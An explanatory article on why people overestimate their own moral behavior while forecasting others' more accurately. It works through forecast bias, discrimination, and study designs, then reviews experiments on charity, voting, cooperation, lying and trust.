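# Overestimating one's own moral behavior while predicting other people's more accurately

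## How forecasts of oneself and of others are compared with behavior

People often predict that they will act more generously, honestly or courageously than they later do. Their predictions about other people tend to be more accurate. Social psychologists have studied this difference for more than two decades, using situations such as a charity drive, an election or a stranger who needs help.

The research uses two kinds of prediction. A self-forecast is a person's prediction of what they will do in a described situation, and a peer forecast is a prediction of what other people like them will do in the same situation. A moral forecasting error is any gap between a forecast and actual moral conduct, including when someone behaves better than predicted, such as by handing in a lost wallet they expected to keep.

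Most people say that they are more likely than their peers to do the right thing. This may be true of any one person, since some people are more generous than others, but it can't be true of the average member of a group, because the members are one another's peers. The claim alone doesn't show where the error lies. People may judge themselves accurately and underestimate others, or they may judge others accurately and overestimate themselves. Epley and Dunning (2000) posed the question this way in *Feeling "holier than thou"*.

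### The third number

In a hypothetical class of 100 students, each student predicts whether they will give to a charity collection next week and how many of the 100 will give. Eighty say they will give, but the average guess is that 50 will. This 30-point gap is the holier-than-thou effect, people's tendency to predict that they are more likely than their peers to do the right thing.

Checking the self-forecast of 80 percent and the peer forecast of 50 percent requires counting how many students give at the collection box. Suppose 45 percent do. This is the base rate, the share of people in a group who actually behave in a given way. The forecast bias is the average forecast minus the base rate, and it is positive when people forecast better conduct than they deliver. The bias is 80 − 45 = +35 points for the self-forecast and 50 − 45 = +5 points for the peer forecast. The students slightly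 overestimated their peers' generosity and overestimated their own by much more.

If S is the self-forecast, P the peer forecast and A the actual rate, the two biases are S − A and P − A. Their difference is S − P, which doesn't depend on A. The holier-than-thou effect is therefore the same size whatever the students go on to do, so it can't show by itself which forecast is more accurate. The table keeps the forecasts of 80 and 50 and changes only the number who give.

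| Students who give | Bias of the self-forecast | Bias of the peer forecast | Where the error lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | −30 | in the view of others |
| 65 | +15 | −15 | in both, equally |
| 50 | +30 | 0 | in the view of oneself |
| 45 | +35 | +5 | mostly in the view of oneself |

A small bias in the peer forecast means only that the average guess was close to the actual figure, and individual guesses can still be far off. If half the class guessed 20 and the other half 80, the guesses would still average 50 and the bias would still be +5, though every student would be wrong by at least 25 points.

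### Who gives, as well as how many

Bias is the average error in a set of forecasts, while discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the people who will act from those who will not, whatever the average error.

Of the 45 students who gave, 42 had said they would and 3 had said they would not. Since 80 students had said yes and 20 had said no, 52.5% of the first group gave, compared with 15% of the second. A student who said yes was therefore three and a half times as likely to give as one who said no. The correlation between answer and act is about 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The students' answers were thus modestly informative about who would give, even though their forecasts overshot the actual rate of giving by 35 percentage points.

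Thirty-eight students predicted they would give but kept their money, and 3 predicted they would not give but did. The bias is the difference between these two counts, 35. A class could therefore have a bias of zero even if many students mispredicted their own behavior, as long as the two kinds of mistakes were equally common.

Discrimination can also fall to zero while the bias stays the same. If 36 of the 80 students who predicted they would give had done so, along with 9 of the 20 who predicted they would not, both groups would have given at 45%. The bias would still be +35, but a student's forecast would not have helped predict what that student did. Forecasts can also be biased and still rank people perfectly, as when three students forecast gifts of $15, $10 and $5 and then give $10, $5 and nothing. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative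 Self-Evaluation*, note that bias can occur alongside near-perfect accuracy about rank order.

Whether bias or discrimination matters more depends on how the forecast is used. A treasurer budgeting for the collection cares about bias, and can correct for it if past classes' forecasts overshot by a similar amount. If a volunteer has time to approach only twenty students, discrimination matters more, because the volunteer needs to know which students are likely to give. The peer forecast in the example can't show this, since it is a single guess about the whole class. To find out whether outsiders can tell givers from non-givers, a researcher has to ask them about particular people.

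### A yes may only mean "probably"

There is an awkward possibility in the example: the +35 may not be a mistake by anybody.

The holier-than-thou gap could arise even if every student judged their own chances of giving correctly. Suppose each of the 80 students who said yes knew that their chance was exactly 52.5%, and each of the 20 who said no knew that theirs was 15%. The question allowed only yes or no, so each student picked the likelier answer. Eighty would say yes, but on average 42 + 3 = 45 would give, a bias of +35. The students would also be about right if they guessed that half the class would give.

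The economist Charles Manski worked this out for survey questions in general in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1989). He assumed that respondents know their true chances of acting and report the more likely outcome. Then at least half of those who say yes should act, and at most half of those who say no. If a share S says yes, the actual rate must therefore lie between S/2 and S/2 + 1/2. With 80% saying yes, the range is 40% to 90%. The 45 givers fall inside the range this formula gives, and so do the 52.5% and the 15%, the first of them only just. In Manski's most forceful example, everyone has a 51% chance of acting, so everyone says yes and about half act.

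The argument assumes that people treat the two possible mistakes as equally bad, so that a yes means "more likely than not". Testing it against a count also requires that no single event affect everyone at once. If a storm closes the campus on collection day, the actual rate collapses and even perfectly judged forecasts look wrong. The argument also doesn't explain every gap. If only 35 students had given, the count would have fallen below the floor of 40, and vanity, or something like it, would again be a possible explanation.

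Manski proposes asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no. If their probabilities are honest and well judged, the average should match the actual rate. If the students put their own chances at 46% on average, most of the 35-point overestimate came from the yes-or-no question. If they say 75%, they are still about 30 points too optimistic, and the question format doesn't explain that gap. This seems the right test, and the wording of the self-forecast is therefore one of the first things to check in any experiment of this kind.

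The wording of the peer forecast also matters. A researcher can ask what percentage of students will do something, or how likely a randomly selected student is to do it. On the usual understanding of probability, these are the same question. Critcher and Dunning (2013), in *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness*, asked 91 Yale undergraduates one or the other about the academic honesty of a large population of students. The average answer was 48% for the population and 62% for the random individual, whom the question identified only by the initials LB. A shift of that size in the invented class would raise the peer forecast from 50 to 64 and its bias from +5 to +19. The self-forecast is always about an individual, so an experimenter who pairs it with a question about a percentage of people changes both whose conduct is at issue and whether the question concerns one person or a group.

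### The same people, or random halves

So far, the same 100 students have made forecasts and then acted. The advantage of this within-person design is that every forecast is paired with an act. Without that pairing, we could not get the 42 and the 3, and so could not measure discrimination.

The main weakness of comparing people's forecasts with their own later behavior is that asking for a forecast can change the behavior. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, telephoned 60 registered students at Ohio State University on the evening before the 1984 presidential election. They asked 32 of them, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote, and all 32 said yes. By the count most generous to the students, 87.5% of those 32 voted, compared with 64.3% of the 28 who were not asked. The bias in the forecasts is therefore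 12.5 percentage points when measured against the forecasters' own turnout, but almost 36 points when measured against the turnout of the students who were not asked.

The samples were tiny, and the statistical test barely passed the usual threshold. A companion experiment on registering to vote found a gap of about 10 points that could easily be chance. But later work points the same way. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 tests and found that asking had a small positive effect on behavior, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was larger for socially desirable acts, for easy ones and among students, conditions close to those of an experiment on charity in a psychology class. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title, note that another review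 reached a different conclusion, and they see only a limited case for using such questions in public health. For measuring forecast bias, the concern is that if asking nudges people toward the conduct they have just predicted, the within-person design makes them look like better forecasters than they are.

Some participants also drop out between the forecast and the follow-up. Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, asked shoppers leaving a hardware store how likely they were to finish a home or garden project within 30 days. They had forecasts from 211 shoppers, permission to contact 192 of them again, and outcomes for 130. The shoppers they lost had answered the opening questions much like the ones they kept, which is some reassurance, but the two groups may still have differed in how many finished their projects. In a study of charitable giving, students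 who gave may be more willing to take the follow-up call than students who didn't, which would make the measured rate of giving too high and the measured bias too low.

The alternative is the split-sample design. A researcher randomly divides the class, describes the collection to 50 students and asks for their forecasts, and sends a real collector to the other 50. As *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) explains, an "equivalent set of respondents" faces the actual situation, and their behavior supplies the true rate for judging both forecasts. Because no student both forecasts and acts, making a forecast cannot influence the behavior being measured. The design also suits situations that work only as a surprise, such as a staged accident, because asking for a forecast would reveal them in advance.

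Because no student has both a forecast and an act, this design can't measure discrimination, meaning whether the students who predicted they would give are the ones who would have given. One random half may also happen to be more generous than the other. With 50 students in the acting half and a rate of 45%, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. A self-forecast bias of +35 is well outside that margin, but a peer bias of +5 could be zero, −5, or +15. It is therefore easier to show that people are wrong about themselves than to show that they are right about others. When the groups are small, "no significant difference" between a peer forecast and the actual rate is weak evidence that the forecast is accurate.

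Both designs depend on people forecasting the same situation that they or their peers will face. The description given to forecasters needs to match the real event, including the size of the gift and whether anyone is watching. The peers they forecast need to be the people who will actually meet the collector, because a student's guess about the whole university can't be fairly judged by what happens in one psychology class. With enough students, a researcher can combine the designs, as Greenwald and colleagues did, by randomly assigning one group to forecast and then act and another only to act. Comparing the two groups' behavior then shows how much being asked for a forecast changed it.

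### Better than average, holier than thou

The better-than-average effect is a similar but separate finding that most people tend to rate themselves above the average person on a desirable trait. Zell and colleagues define it by ratings of one's current abilities, attributes or personality, so it differs from a forecast of a particular act. A student can believe that she is more generous than most and also correctly forecast that she won't donate next Tuesday because rent is due.

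Researchers measure the better-than-average effect by asking people to rate themselves against the average person on a single scale, rate themselves and the average person separately, say whether they are above or below average, or state the percentage of people they surpass. Only the last measure gives a clear contradiction when most people place themselves in the upper half. With the others, most people can be above average. For example, if nine students give $10 and a tenth gives nothing, the mean is $9 and nine of the ten gave more than that.

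Forecasts of a specific act can be compared with what people do, but ratings of general traits such as honesty usually can't be. When people rate themselves as more honest than the average person, they may be overrating themselves or underrating others, and part of the gap may not be an error at all. Tappin and McKay (2016) point out in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* that people know less about others than about themselves, so a careful rater will keep the average person near the middle of the scale, which produces a gap even without vanity.

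In their work on overconfidence, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish overestimating oneself relative to a fact from placing oneself too high among other people, and they criticize researchers for often treating the two as interchangeable. The term "holier-than-thou" has been used for both. Dunning uses it when self-forecasts (here 80) exceed peer forecasts (50). Zell and colleagues use it when the share of people who predict they will do good (80) exceeds the share who do (45), which is a positive bias in the self-forecast. If all 80 promised gifts arrived, the students would still be holier than thou by 30 points in Dunning's sense, but not in Zell and colleagues' sense.

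## Generosity, voting and cooperation: the main experiments

Epley and Dunning ran four studies to test whether people are too cynical about their peers or too flattering about themselves. Each study compared students' predictions about a generous or selfless act with what students did. Two further studies in the same paper looked at how people use base rates, which bears on why the error arises.

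### Daffodils for a cancer charity

The first study took place around Daffodil Days, a four-day event at Cornell University that raised money for the American Cancer Society. According to Carey (2009) in the *New York Times*, the researchers asked 251 students five weeks beforehand to predict whether they and their peers would buy flowers. Eighty-three percent predicted that they would buy at least one daffodil, and they predicted that 56 percent of their peers would. In the end, 43 percent of the same students bought one.

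About 208 students said they would buy a flower and about 108 did, assuming the researchers reached all 251 again. So at least 100 students predicted a purchase they didn't make, or more if anyone who said no bought one.

Because the same students forecast and then acted, being asked for a forecast may have led some of them to buy flowers, much as Greenwald and colleagues' question seemed to raise voter turnout. If so, fewer than 43 percent would have bought flowers without being asked. The effect was probably small, though, because five weeks passed between the forecast and the sale.

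Neither Carey nor Dunning explains how the researchers knew who had bought a flower. The obvious method is to ask the students, but those who had promised to buy a daffodil would have had some reason to claim that they did. False claims would again make 43 percent too high. If either flaw made the true rate lower, the students overestimated themselves by more than reported, but their forecast for their peers was also further off.

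The students overestimated their peers' generosity by 13 points, which was less than they overestimated their own. The margin of error on a rate of 43 percent among 251 people is about 6 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the 13-point error. Carey writes that people's forecasts for their peers tend to be "dead-on accurate", but that overstates their accuracy in this study.

### A game played for money

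The second study used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

In *The Faults of Others*, Haidt (2006) reports the same results as Dunning. Eighty-four percent of the students predicted that they would cooperate, and they expected 64 percent of others to do so. In the real game, 61 percent cooperated.

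With 100 players, a 3-point error in predicting other people doesn't establish that the forecasts are that accurate, because the margin of error on a 61 percent rate is almost 10 points. It takes about 1,000 players to bring the margin down to 3. The 23-point error in the self-forecasts is much less likely to be due to chance. It would be statistically significant even if only 50 students had made forecasts and another 50 had played.

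The game also differs from the daffodil sale because students' expectations of others can change what they do themselves. Many people are willing to cooperate if their partner will too, but don't want to be the only one who does. A student who predicts that they will cooperate and then betrays their partner may have become greedy once the money was real, or may have lost confidence in the other player. Only greed is clearly a failure of generosity. Both probably contribute to the 23-point gap.

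### Five dollars and a charity appeal

In the third study, the researchers paid people $5 for taking part, then asked them to imagine receiving a particular charity appeal and to predict how much of the money they and others would give. According to Haidt, the participants predicted $2.44 for themselves and $1.83 for others. When the researchers ran the study again with a real appeal, the average gift was $1.53.

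This is arguably the best designed of the studies with available figures. The forecasters had just earned the same $5 as the people who faced the real appeal, so they only had to imagine being asked to give. The forecasts and the gifts also came from separate runs of the study. People gave on the spot, which leaves little room for misremembering.

People predicted that they would give away 49 percent of their money and that others would give away 37 percent. The actual figure was 31 percent, so they overestimated their own giving by 91 cents and other people's by 30 cents.

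### Sparing someone else an unpleasant task

The fourth study was probably about volunteering for an unpleasant laboratory experiment so that a 10-year-old girl wouldn't have to do it. In an article for The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Dunning lists this among the acts that people overpredict in themselves, along with buying a flower for charity, voting for president, keeping a romantic relationship going, and cooperating when money is at stake. He credits the whole list to the 2000 paper and a 2006 paper by the same two researchers, without saying which paper covers which act. Sparing the girl is the only act left that fits a paper about generous or selfless behavior. Dunning gives no figures for it, and says only that people mispredicted themselves and were roughly accurate about their peers.

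The psychologist Daniel Batson tested how people behave when such a choice is real. According to Haidt, Batson told students, one at a time, that one member of a pair would earn raffle tickets for correct answers and the other would earn nothing. Each student decided privately who got which role, and the partner would be told that the roles had been assigned at random. They could flip a coin to decide. About half the students left the coin in its plastic bag, and 90 percent of those gave themselves the better role. Of the half who took the coin out, 90 percent also ended up with the better role, though a fair coin would have given it to about 50 percent.

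Batson didn't ask for forecasts, so his experiments can't measure a forecast bias. However, the students who had reported the most concern for others on morality questionnaires weeks earlier were more likely to open the bag, which gave the appearance of fairness, but no more likely to give the partner the better role. People presumably rely on that view of themselves as caring people when they forecast their own conduct.

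### Voting

Voting is the best known of these results outside generosity. Dunning reports that 90 percent of eligible students in a large psychology class said they would vote in an upcoming presidential election. Other students predicted that 67 percent of them would, and 61 percent did. He credits this to Study 2 of the 2000 paper, but he also gives "Study 2" as the source of the prisoner's dilemma, and Haidt agrees that the second study was the game. The voting study therefore probably comes from the 2006 paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction*. The apparent misattribution gives no particular reason to doubt the voting figures, but they come only from Dunning's summary, while a second writer repeats the figures for the daffodils and the game.

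The peer forecast here is also of a different kind. In the daffodil study, students guessed a percentage of their peers. In the voting study, each student passed on some facts about themselves to another student, such as how interested they were in the election and how pleased they would be if their candidate won. The other student then predicted whether that particular person would vote. The 67 percent sums up many judgments about individuals, made with inside information. Critcher and Dunning later found that people expect more honesty of a random individual than of a population, so a plain question about the percentage of the class might well have produced a lower number. It might have landed closer to 61 percent, or fallen below it. (The study also measured the discrimination of both kinds of forecast.)

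The 29-point bias may not generalize to other groups of voters. Greenwald and colleagues' students overestimated their own turnout by only 12.5 points, but they had already registered and were predicting just one day ahead. Dunning's students were eligible to vote, but some may still have had to register.

Surveys of the wider electorate show a different pattern. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* compares the predictions of 29,403 respondents, from seven surveys across three elections, with validated voting records. Many people who said they would vote didn't, and many who said they wouldn't vote did. As the title indicates, these errors roughly canceled out, leaving little bias on average.

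The surveys are far larger than the one lecture class in which 90 percent predicted they would vote and 61 percent did. Their data came from pollsters and political organizations, so their respondents were probably closer to ordinary voters than psychology students are. The surveys don't show that the class result was wrong, but they do show that overpredicting one's own turnout by 29 points isn't a general fact about people. The size of the bias, and perhaps its existence, depends on whom researchers ask and when. The evidence that people overestimate their own good conduct is therefore weaker for voting than for giving.

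### The size of the two errors

The table puts the four sets of figures side by side. The errors are forecast biases, in percentage points except for the donation.

| Act | Self-forecast | Peer forecast | Actual | Error about oneself | Error about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% | +40 | +13 |
| Cooperating in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% | +23 | +3 |
| Voting | 90% | 67% | 61% | +29 | +6 |
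| Donating from $5 | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 | +$0.91 | +$0.30 |

In every row, participants overestimated both themselves and their peers, and their error about themselves was at least three times as large. None of these groups was cynical about its peers, which the rival explanation requires them to be.

All four forecasts of peers' behavior were too high, though the smaller errors could be due to chance. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, all four would err in the same direction one time in eight. But the daffodil error is too large to attribute to chance, and it is the only one with a known sample size. The results suggest that people predicted others' behavior more accurately than their own, but still somewhat too optimistically.

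### Could the students have been right about themselves?

Manski's argument that a yes may only mean "more likely than not" applies directly to three of the four rows. Even if no one misjudged their own behavior, his formula allows an actual rate anywhere from 41.5 to 91.5 percent for the daffodils, 42 to 92 percent for the game, and 45 to 95 percent for voting. All three actual rates fall within these ranges.

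The results for the game and the vote fall well within that range. Suppose 65 percent of the students who said they would cooperate did so, along with 40 percent of those who said they wouldn't. That gives a total of 61 percent, the actual rate, and every student could still have judged their own chances perfectly. Similar numbers work for the vote. If the students answered yes or no, the averages alone can't show that anyone in these two studies was mistaken about themselves.

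The daffodil result is harder to explain without misjudgment. For 83 percent of students to predict that they would buy a daffodil and only 43 percent to do so, nearly everyone who said yes would need a chance of buying only just above one half, and those who said no would need an average chance of no more than 9 percent. That is possible but would be strange, since the students who said yes presumably included some who buy a daffodil every spring.

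The donation study asked students for an amount, so they couldn't round a 51 percent chance of giving up to a yes. They could still round in a similar way. A person with a 60 percent chance of giving $3 and a 40 percent chance of giving nothing might predict $3, although such people would give $1.80 on average. But someone who will probably give nothing might predict zero and occasionally give something. The average gift was $1.53 out of $5, so there were probably many of these people, and their unexpected gifts would offset some of the overestimate. Rounding might explain part of the 91-cent gap between predicted and actual gifts, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

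The evidence that people misjudge their own generosity comes mainly from the daffodil and donation experiments. The cooperation game and voting experiments are consistent with that conclusion but add little support for it, unless the researchers asked participants for probabilities.

### Forgetting, and other ordinary reasons

A student who meant to buy a daffodil and didn't may have lacked generosity, but may also have had no cash, been busy for four days, or not passed any daffodils for sale. Voting has the same problem, since a student may have to register and get to a polling place. In the game and the donation study, the researchers presented the choice directly to the student, who couldn't forget or miss it.

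The errors were smaller in the game and the donation study, where people couldn't forget to act. Self-forecasts were too high by 40 percentage points for the flowers and 29 for the vote, compared with 23 for the game and 18 percent of the available money for the donation. The four studies differ in many other ways, so this ordering is weak evidence, but it's what one would expect if part of the daffodil error came from forgetting and had nothing to do with morality.

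People also overestimate themselves on tasks that don't involve generosity. Dunning's article in The Psychologist describes students who finished their theses three weeks later than their "most realistic" estimate and a week later than their worst-case one. Poon and colleagues did related research on hardware-store shoppers and their home projects. If people generally expect to get more done than they do, some of the overestimation at a charity sale will come from that optimism, though it will look like moral vanity.

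The laboratory studies suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Students in the donation study had the money, the time and the request, and still gave less than the forecasters had predicted. But the 18-point gap in the donation study is a better single estimate of how much people overrate their own generosity than the 40-point gap in the daffodil study.

### Who took part, and how much it cost them

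The participants in these experiments were mostly students, and the best documented study drew on a single university. Students may overestimate themselves more than their parents would, because they have had fewer elections and charity drives in which to learn what they actually do. A student who has skipped the last five daffodil sales should be less likely to predict buying at the sixth. The large voting surveys, where forecasts were nearly right on average, would fit this explanation, though they differ from the student experiments in more than age.

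The holier-than-thou effect has also appeared among students unlike Cornell's. Carey describes a 2002 study in which researchers at Baylor University in Texas and Simpson University in California surveyed 249 students, most of them church members. On average, the students considered themselves almost twice as likely as their peers to follow commandments such as loving one's neighbor. But the researchers did not measure how often the students actually followed the commandments, so there is no base rate to check their estimates against.

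The stakes were also small (five dollars, a flower, an hour at a polling station), and it isn't clear how larger ones would change the error. Larger stakes might widen the gap, because it's easy to be generous with imaginary money and the difference between imaginary and real money grows with the sum. Or they might narrow it, because people take a forecast about a large sacrifice more seriously and admit that they wouldn't make it. Few people say they would give away half their savings, for example. Without evidence on this from these experiments, the gaps of 23 and 40 points can't be assumed to hold for kidney donation or whistleblowing.

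### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

*Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (2008), by Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, extended these experiments to people from different cultures, testing how they divided a reward, donated money and avoided rude behavior. People from individualist cultures again overestimated how generously they would act, while the predictions about peers were again roughly accurate. People from collectivist cultures were mostly more accurate about themselves. In at least one of the studies, the researchers asked children at a summer school on Mallorca to give candy to other children.

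This is a conceptual replication, a test of the same idea with other people and other tasks. It makes it less likely that the result depends on something peculiar to daffodils or Cornell. But Dunning is an author of both papers, so the replication isn't independent. Researchers who expect a result can unintentionally favor it through many small decisions about wording, sample and analysis.

The usual protection is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. No large preregistered replication of the four studies from 2000 seems to exist. The closest is a replication of a different experiment, on cheating, in which people behaved more honestly than they had predicted. Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad ran this replication, announced in Urban's *Published in JESP* (2024), and their first experiment had 1,839 participants.

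Researchers could run a similar test of generosity by repeating the donation study, which needs only a small payment and a real appeal. They could randomly assign people to forecast or to give, and ask the forecasters for the probability of each possible gift as well as a single amount. With a thousand people in each group, they could settle whether the 91-cent error about oneself and the 30-cent error about other people are real. The second is harder to establish and is the question the existing studies leave most open.

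## How accurate forecasts of other people are

Students in the generosity and voting studies slightly overestimated their peers' moral behavior, by 3 to 13 percentage points. In most experiments on cheating and on sharing money with strangers, people made the opposite and often larger error, expecting others to lie or keep the money far more often than they did. Whether peer forecasts are accurate depends on the task and on what "accurate" means, since researchers have used the word in at least three ways.

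In the most demanding sense, forecasts are accurate if their average matches the base rate. Forecasts can also be accurate about how behavior changes with the situation. If a new kind of appeal raises the share of people who give from 40 to 70 percent, forecasts for the two appeals should differ by about 30 points. Someone who guessed 60 and then 90 percent would be 20 points too high both times, but could still tell you which appeal to use.

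In the weakest sense, peer forecasts are accurate if they miss by less than self-forecasts. Suppose 20 percent of people help a stranger, 90 percent say they would, and on average they expect 60 percent of others to help. The peer forecast is closer than the self-forecast, but it is still three times the true figure. The generosity studies support accuracy mainly in this sense.

### Lying about a die

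*Beliefs versus Reality* (Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad, 2026) is the largest test of the average forecast. It pools 31 comparisons from 11 of the researchers' own experiments, with about 8,100 responses. In most of these, participants could lie anonymously for a small bonus, with no risk of punishment, and also estimated how many other participants would lie. Participants overestimated other people's dishonesty by 13.6 percentage points on average, a forecast bias of −13.6 because they expected worse conduct than occurred. The error was about three-fifths as large as the typical spread of the guesses (g = 0.61).

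Most of the experiments used a die-roll game. A participant silently picks a number from one to six, watches a die roll, and earns money for reporting that the two match. Nobody can check the pick, so the researchers can't tell who lied. But if everyone is honest, about one in six participants (16.7 percent) should report a match by luck, so a rate well above that means some of them lied.

In one of the experiments that Martuza (2024), in *Essays in Moral Decisions*, his doctoral dissertation, describes, 41.8 percent reported a match. Subtracting the lucky guesses leaves about 25 percent of all participants who claimed a match they didn't have. Only those who guessed wrong had a reason to lie, so the rate among people who faced the temptation is higher:

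(41.8 − 16.7) / 83.3 = 30 percent.

The game can therefore measure the average error in people's forecasts but not discrimination, because no forecast about a particular person can be checked.

The researchers in that experiment explained the arithmetic, asked in plain terms what percentage would falsely report a match, and promised a bonus for the closest guesses. One group made its forecasts before playing, and the researchers compared them with how a separate group behaved. The average forecast was 49 percent, but the actual figure was 25 percent. Even if the forecasters were thinking only of people who had guessed wrong, their average was about 19 points too high.

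People who have no idea what others will do would also tend to forecast about 50 percent. In another of the experiments, participants estimated on average that 63 percent of people would report a match, and 45 percent did. But someone who thought that half of the unlucky guessers would lie would have answered 58 percent, so the average estimate was only slightly more cynical than that. I don't think the die-roll results can separate cynicism from ignorance very well, because most people don't cheat in these games, and anyone who guesses "about half" will look like a pessimist.

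Eight of the 31 comparisons have a different problem. They used imaginary shopping situations, such as returning goods fraudulently or leaving a self-checkout without reporting a billing error, so the "actual" rate was the share of participants who said they would do it. If people overstate their own honesty when they predict their own behavior, the true error about others is smaller than it looks. In three of the four self-checkout conditions, the gap was within 3 points of zero anyway.

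The 23 comparisons with real money are more convincing. Participants overestimated dishonesty in all of them, by 6 to 26 points and about 16 on average, according to the dissertation's draft figures, which differ slightly from the published ones. The researchers designed most of the experiments to test something else and included all that met their criteria, so selective publication is unlikely to explain the result.

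Individual guesses varied widely. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*, reports that 63.5 percent of participants overestimated cheating by at least 5 points and about a quarter underestimated it, so roughly one in ten came close. Participants who had been honest also overestimated cheating, though the draft analysis found a larger error among those more likely to have cheated.

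All of these participants were Americans recruited online. In *Stronger Conspiracy Beliefs Are Associated With a Stronger Tendency to Act Dishonestly*, Alper, Toribio-Flórez and colleagues found the same tendency among about 2,400 people in Turkey, Canada and South Africa, using a paid lying task. It was stronger among those who believed in conspiracy theories. In *From belief to deceit*, Mason, Wiley and Ames found that negotiators were also pessimistic about other people's ethics and tended to assume that others were like themselves.

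### Managers, and what happens when people learn the rate

Professional managers, whose job includes preventing fraud, were no better than ordinary participants at predicting how many people would lie in the die-roll game. Martuza and colleagues asked 285 managers, who predicted on average that 55 percent would lie. The true figure was about 30 percent.

The managers also estimated how common six real offenses are, including workplace theft, padded expense reports and insurance fraud, and how many people would admit to each in an anonymous survey. They thought many more people commit these offenses than would admit to them. They may well be right, since offenders have reasons not to confess. Without a measured rate for each offense, these estimates can't show that managers are too cynical about real fraud.

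To test whether people would revise their views, the researchers also gave half of 981 adults a short text explaining that about 70 percent of people are honest in such tests and that most people overestimate cheating by about 14 points. The other half read a general description of the research without the figures. Those who read the figures expressed more general trust, expected others to be fairer and more helpful, and scored lower on cynicism.

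In a similar experiment with 741 managers, the figures lowered support for surveillance and strict rules in five of six business scenarios. As Dolan notes, the good news may have just put readers in a more generous mood, and the researchers measured only stated attitudes. The text also told participants which mistake people usually make, so some could guess what the researchers hoped to see. Still, people who change their minds after one paragraph probably didn't hold the cynical belief very firmly, which fits the idea that many of them were guessing.

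### Trusting a stranger with five dollars

Experiments on trust ask people to predict whether a stranger will treat them well. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* describes a game in which a participant can keep $5 or pass it to a stranger, who may give back $10 or nothing. Passing the money on earns more than keeping it, on average, if more than half of strangers give back the $10. The researchers told participants that the chance of meeting a trustworthy person was either 46 or 80 percent, so trusting was worth an average of $4.60 or $8.

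Participants who aren't told the chance that someone is trustworthy underestimate it. In a 2010 study, Fetchenhauer and Dunning showed people short videos of others and asked whether they would trust each one in a trust game. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, participants underestimated how many were trustworthy, even when paid for accurate estimates.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning argue that people underestimate how trustworthy others are because they get feedback on only one kind of mistake. They find out when they have trusted a dishonest person, but when they refuse to trust an honest one, they usually never learn that the money would have come back.

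Suppose 60 percent of strangers are trustworthy. An optimist believes 80 percent are and a pessimist believes 40 percent are, so their average belief is correct. The optimist repeatedly hands over the $5, sees it returned about six times in ten, and lowers their estimate to 60 percent. The pessimist expects worse than even odds, so they always keep the money, never see what strangers would do, and stay at 40 percent. The average belief is now 50 percent, which is 10 points too low, even though neither person reasoned badly from what they saw.

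The video study tested this by varying the feedback. Some participants learned how a person had behaved only if they had trusted that person. Others learned how everyone had behaved, including the people they hadn't trusted, and a third group got no feedback. Those who got full feedback became less cynical than the other two groups. This shows that full feedback reduces the error, but not that one-sided experience caused the cynicism participants already had when they arrived.

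A rival explanation is that people are cautious on purpose. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* calls this "better safe than sorry". Being cheated may be worse than missing a good partner, so assuming the worst could serve people well. Two results count against caution as the full explanation. Paying people for accurate estimates should have given them a reason to drop a protective bias, but it didn't improve their estimates. In the die-roll game, liars took money from the researchers, so forecasters had nothing to protect, but they still expected too much lying. Caution could still have become a habit that people apply where it isn't needed.

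### Sharing money when the stakes change

Molnár and Heintz, in *Beliefs about people's prosociality*, measured the average forecast and how it changed with the situation. Their 117 participants, from 35 countries, played a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. The divider chose between two fixed splits, for example 700 units for themselves and 200 for the other player versus 600 each.

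The recipient had a private alternative, which the divider didn't know about. In each round they could accept whatever the divider had chosen or take a sure amount. The researchers varied that amount in twenty steps and looked for the point at which the recipient began to prefer it. A recipient who switches at 360 values the gamble at 360, and, if they are indifferent to risk, must believe that the chance of an even split is

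(360 − 200) / (600 − 200) = 40 percent.

The researchers adjusted for each participant's attitude to risk, which they had measured beforehand. Afterward they also asked participants directly how many dividers out of 100 had chosen each split.

On average, participants expected 64 percent of dividers to take the 700 and leave 200, but only 22 percent did. Guessing "about half" can't explain this error, because the average forecast was well above 50 percent. The beliefs implied by participants' choices were also too cynical, but less so than their direct estimates. Participants earned no money for the direct estimates, so they may have put less thought into them.

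Participants were better at predicting how choices change with the situation. Across four pairs of splits, their estimates of selfishness rose and fell with the real choices. They expected the fewest selfish choices where leaving the other player worse off also cost the divider money, though their estimates were still far above the 7 percent who did it. They overestimated selfishness in every pair but one, in which the divider chose which player got 500 and which got 100, and 90 percent of dividers kept the 500. But participants' choices implied almost the same belief about that pair, where the generous option meant giving up 400, as about one in which the divider could give up just 100 to hand the other player 400 more. At least here, their forecasts didn't change enough with the situation.

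A small pilot study may show when people predict others' behavior accurately. The researchers told 20 participants in advance about the sure amount, so dividers knew that the recipient had another option. Dividers took the selfish split in the vast majority of cases. Recipients expected this and often took the sure amount.

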